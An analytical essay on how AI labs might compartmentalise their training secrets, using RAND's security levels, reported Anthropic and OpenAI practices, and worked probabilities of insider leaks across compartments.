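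ISL1 adds ordinary good security, such as two-step logins, encryption and activity logs. Chen can still open the training team's repository and read the full method, as can anyone else in the company, so one stolen password is enough to expose it.

At ISL2, the company shares sensitive work only with the teams that need it, and Chen can no longer open the repository. She asks her manager, who contacts the training team's leader, and the leader sends her a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. An attacker who takes over her account gets that summary and the data team's own files. Only habit and good judgement prevent the team leader from sending the full method.

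ISL3 formalises the habit by giving each compartment a codeword, an authorisation list and its own confidentiality agreement. The training team's compartment is ALPINE and Chen's is SUMMIT. A researcher inside ALPINE writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, and sends it to SUMMIT through a channel that records every transfer. The monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has passed between these two compartments before. An attacker who controlled all of SUMMIT's systems would get only the summary from ALPINE. A spy who tried to collect material from several compartments would leave a record of requests.

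At ISL4, two authorised people in ALPINE have to approve the request, and Chen's copy of the summary carries a unique mark that would identify it if it turned up elsewhere. The operating system tags any document she bases on the summary and restricts where she can send it. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so even an attacker who controlled every SUMMIT server could not read ALPINE's files. An employee planted by a foreign state would see only one compartment.

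At ISL5 the two teams work in separate, shielded buildings, and nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once. Chen does not know who works in ALPINE, and her request goes through administrators who are not allowed to see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a physical storage device, with two people required to be present. An adversary who wanted both compartments would have to run a separate operation against each.

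Chen learns roughly the same thing at ISL2 and every level above it, and so does an attacker who compromises her. The largest cut in the number of people who can see the method therefore comes at ISL2, which the researchers consider cheap and close to normal good practice. The higher levels make the restrictions harder to bypass and protect against an attacker who starts with Chen's account and tries to gain more access.

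In this example, the summary itself may still be worth stealing. If it told Chen that the method worked best on a mixture heavy in web text, a competitor could use that fact at once. And at every level, the ALPINE researchers still know the whole method, so an adversary who recruits one of them can get it without Chen.

### Two proposals for a smaller group

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say how many people a compartment should hold, but Aschenbrenner guessed in *Situational Awareness* that dozens of people need to know about each breakthrough. He argued that a lab could vet those people, wall off their work and monitor them closely.

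Need-to-know rules would help a great deal with a single secret. If 36 people know it and 0.5% of holders are compromised, which is Dean's starting estimate, the chance that at least one of the 36 is passing it on is about 17%, compared with 99% for 1,000 people. But a recipe contains many breakthroughs. In the middle case worked out earlier for OpenAI, 20 breakthroughs had 360 different holders, and the chance that at least one of them is compromised is 84%.

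More people would still know the basic idea, so the proposal also assumes that leaking the idea without the details would do little harm. That may not be true if a strong competitor learns it, since several labs built reasoning models within months of seeing that OpenAI's o1 worked.

Dean forecasts a much deeper cut for a lab's recent secrets as a whole. He expects the number of employees with privileged access at the leading US company to fall from about 2,000 in 2026 to 200 during 2027, and to about 100 by the end of that year. Need-to-know rules are only part of the reason. His scenario also assumes that AI systems automate a large share of the research, that the US government steps in after China steals a frontier model's weights, and that the company fires people as well as restricting their access. The forecast therefore does not show that a lab that still needs human researchers could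 get a tenfold cut by adopting strict compartments.

Dean expects the 200 to include a spy or coerced employee, and predicts that this person will lose access when the number falls to 100. But if the company chose the remaining 100 without knowing who the spy was, the spy would have an even chance of keeping access. Dean thinks that after this cut, protection against the most capable states would take another three to six months, with researchers moved to isolated sites and AI systems doing much of the surveillance.

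Dean counts everyone who may see more than a tenth of a lab's most useful recent text, so dividing a lab into a few large compartments would not lower his count. A person in one of five equal compartments would still see a fifth of the text. With ten or more equal compartments, the count would drop to the people who work in more than one. A lab could go from 2,000 privileged employees to a few dozen by this measure, even though each of the 2,000 still knew something worth stealing.

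### What labs have reported

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company limited knowledge of each "compute multiplier", a design change that makes training more efficient, to the people who needed it. As a result, he said, very few people could leak all of these secrets, while more could leak one. He did not say how many people were in either group. He also said that a company of 1,000 people in which everyone knows every secret is guaranteed to have a leaker and a spy, which is close to the 99% that Dean's rate implies.

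Anthropic had a small staff at the time and had been using these measures for only a few months. It now appears to employ thousands, and Amodei's account does not show how well the rule worked as the company grew.

Unnamed people described OpenAI's practice to the Financial Times in July 2025. *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (Gülen, 2025) relays that the company limited information about o1 to designated team members while developing the model, a policy it called "tenting". Employees who worked on o1, then codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

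OpenAI's need-to-know rule was crude at first. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) quotes one person as saying, "you either had everything or nothing". Such a rule reduces the number of people who hold the secret, but each of them may know all of it. The same person said that OpenAI later began giving people access to some things but not others, which is closer to what RAND describes.

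The tent may help explain why o1's method stayed inside OpenAI for about ten months before release, but nobody has published how many people were in it. OpenAI told reporters that it tightened security as part of a general investment, not in response to a particular incident.

### The arithmetic of a divided secret

An illustrative example shows how much dividing a recipe can achieve. Suppose that the recipe has five equally useful parts, that 500 people know all of it, and that 0.5% of holders are compromised, independently of one another. The chance that an adversary has at least one source among them, and so can get the whole recipe, is

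1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 92%

If the lab splits the 500 people into five compartments of 100, one for each part of the recipe, the chance that a given compartment contains a compromised person is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. An adversary needs a source in every compartment to get the whole recipe, and the chance of there being one in all five is 0.39^5, or about 1%.

The chance that the adversary gets at least one part is still 92%, because the lab has the same 500 people and each of them still knows something. Compartments hardly change the chance of a leak, but they reduce how much a leak reveals. The adversary would get an average of 4.6 of the five parts before the split and about two after it.

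A real lab also has *cross-compartment staff*, people whose work requires them to see several or all of the parts. If 30 of them see everything, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 14%. The chance of losing the whole recipe rises back to about 15%, including the small chance that the adversary assembles the parts from separate compartments. On average the adversary now gets about 2.4 parts.

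In general, let q be the compromised share, k the number of compartments, m the number of people in each, and c the number of cross-compartment staff. The chance that the adversary gets the whole recipe is

W = 1 − (1 − q)^c × (1 − [1 − (1 − q)^m]^k)

With q at 0.5% and five compartments of 100, W depends almost entirely on c:

| Cross-compartment staff | Chance that the adversary gets the whole recipe |
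|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 30 | 15% |
| 60 | 27% |
| 100 | 40% |

Dividing the specialists into more compartments does not help much. If the lab used ten compartments of 50, the chance of an adversary having a source in every one would be less than one in a million, but with the same 30 cross-compartment staff, the chance of losing the whole recipe would still be 14%. Halving the 500 specialists, to five compartments of 50, also leaves it at 14%. Cutting the cross-compartment staff from 30 to 15 lowers it to 8%.

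The example assumes that the 30 are as likely to be compromised as anyone else. They may be more loyal, because the lab knows them better and can vet them thoroughly. If only 0.1% of them were compromised, the chance of losing everything would be about 4%. But they are also the people an adversary would most like to recruit. If a concentrated effort raised the compromised share to 2%, the chance would be 46%, which is higher than if there were 100 of them with no better vetting.

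### When compromises are connected

The 1% figure depends on the compartments being compromised independently, and there are good reasons to doubt that. A spy can recruit a friend in another compartment, much as Marta Velazquez brought Ana Montes into Cuban intelligence. An adversary who already holds two parts knows what is missing and can look for people who have it. At lower security levels, Chen probably knows ALPINE's staff and could point an adversary towards them. RAND's ISL5 makes this harder by hiding their identities from her.

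Suppose that each compartment still has a 39% chance of containing a compromised person. If the compartments are fully independent, the chance that all five are compromised is about 1%. If a source in one always means a source in the others, the chance is 39%, which is the maximum because all five can't be compromised more often than any one of them. A weaker positive connection gives a chance between those two numbers, but nobody has the data to say where.

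Uncertainty about the compromised share has a similar effect. In the earlier case, the share was equally likely to be 0.05% or 0.95%, perhaps depending on how hard a foreign state is trying. Under that assumption, the chance that the adversary gets all five parts without any cross-compartment source rises from 1% to about 4%, because a state that is trying hard has a better chance against every compartment at once.

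A system that serves every compartment connects them even if no employee works across them. If an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into such a system, such as the login server, the chance of losing the whole recipe is at least 11% with no cross-compartment staff and about 23% with 30. This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want compartments to have separate keys at ISL4 and separate suppliers at ISL5.

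### Who has to see across the boundaries

How far a lab can cut the number depends on how few cross-compartment staff it can manage with. Debugging is one reason that group is hard to shrink. A fault like the K2 flagship's jump in loss can come from the data, the training settings or the model's design, and someone who can see only one of these may not be able to find the cause. If six people in each of the five compartments were allowed to look into the others when a run failed, they alone would make up the 30 in the example.

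Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that barring staff from working across compartments, as ISL5 does for the most sensitive ones, is particularly difficult in AI research because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. Chen could do her job with a summary, but a researcher who wanted to redesign the data and the training method together would need more than that.

Leaders need to know about more of the work, but in less detail. An executive who divides computing power between projects can know that a method cuts training costs by 30% without knowing how it works. But the summary must be accurate and complete enough for the decision, and an executive who used to be a researcher will want to check it. If OpenAI gave the details to all 30 or so people with power on its organisation chart, it would again reach the limit in the example.

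Administrators may be able to open all the files without understanding them. At ISL3, the RAND researchers would give them special access only for as long as a task requires, and would split the most sensitive encryption keys so that nobody holds a whole key. The operating system doesn't enforce the boundaries against privileged users until ISL4. Before then, a lab has to count administrators as cross-compartment staff, because a thief who controls an administrator's account can copy the files and have someone else read them. Adding 20 administrators to the 30 people in the example would raise the chance from 15% to about 23%.

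AI assistants that can open code their users cannot may cross need-to-know boundaries more often than any employee. A lab could give each assistant only the permissions of the person using it. RAND's ISL4 goes further and forbids assistants that run on an outside company's servers.

The same problem makes Dean's cut harder to interpret. He expects few people to have access because AI systems will do much of the research, but those systems would need access across compartments for the same reasons researchers do. A small number of people would then control a system with access to the whole recipe. There would be far fewer human holders, but each remaining account would be worth more to an adversary, who would gain as much by taking one over, or by reading the system's logs, as by recruiting a senior researcher.

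Staff also take knowledge with them when they change compartments. If one in ten of the 500 specialists moved each year, 50 people would know two parts of the recipe after the first year. RAND's ISL5 requires a formal review of such moves and, where appropriate, a cooling-off period. Its ISL4 asks people in powerful roles to rotate and take compulsory holidays so that their stand-ins might notice misconduct, but each rotation also teaches the replacement something new.

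Finally, need-to-know rules cannot make people forget what they already know. A lab that divided its recipe today would still have 500 people who knew all of the existing version. If it replaced its secrets at an even pace over a year, those people would still know half of the current recipe after six months. The lab would get only part of the benefit until the old recipe was out of date, and anyone who left before then would take the whole old recipe to their next job.

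This matters most for a cut that relies on firing people. Going from 2,000 privileged employees to 200 means 1,800 lose access. If the company dismissed a third of them, 600 people who had recently known valuable secrets would be looking for work, perhaps with a grievance. Dean's count of current employees would fall at once, but it would take months for the number of people able to help a rival to fall. Dismissals would still help, because a dismissed spy cannot report on new work.

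### Whether the security is worth the slowdown

SiliconANGLE reported that people at OpenAI found tenting made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the same effects in general. Their ISL1 and ISL2 impose little burden, and ISL3 brings noticeable constraints like those defence contractors already accept. ISL4 and ISL5 would require the company to change how it operates, with restrictions on travel and remote work and possibly living quarters on site.

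The experts the RAND researchers consulted mostly agreed on the basic levels and on the central role of compartments. They disagreed sharply about measures that would damage productivity, collaboration or a company's culture. Both sides generally accepted that strong security would be expensive and that states were a real threat, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified the expense for a particular organisation. That depends on how much the organisation's secrets are worth, which the researchers chose not to estimate.

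In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says the United States would be better off if its labs worked at 90% of their current speed and kept their lead than if they worked at full speed and China stole their secrets immediately. He also thinks that labs will face strict security eventually, and that introducing it gradually would slow research less than a sudden crackdown.

His comparison is the most favourable one for his case, because it sets perfect protection against total loss. A 10% slowdown sets a lab back 1.2 months a year. By a more modest test, that is worthwhile if the added security keeps a foreign competitor at least 1.2 months further behind each year than it would otherwise be. Open-weight developers trail by roughly three to seven months, partly because of a shortage of computing power. Better secrecy could plausibly add the required delay, but it isn't obvious that it would.

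A lab that adopts these rules loses the 1.2 months to any American competitor that doesn't, unless its own leaks were what kept that competitor close. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, since each lab bears the burden of its own security while the whole country shares the benefit. This is a reason to impose the rules on every lab at once, because any single lab has little incentive to go first.

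The decision is even harder because the isolated buildings and cleared staff that ISL5 requires can take years to arrange, and most algorithmic secrets lose their value sooner than that. A lab would therefore have to commit the money before discovering the secrets it wanted to protect.
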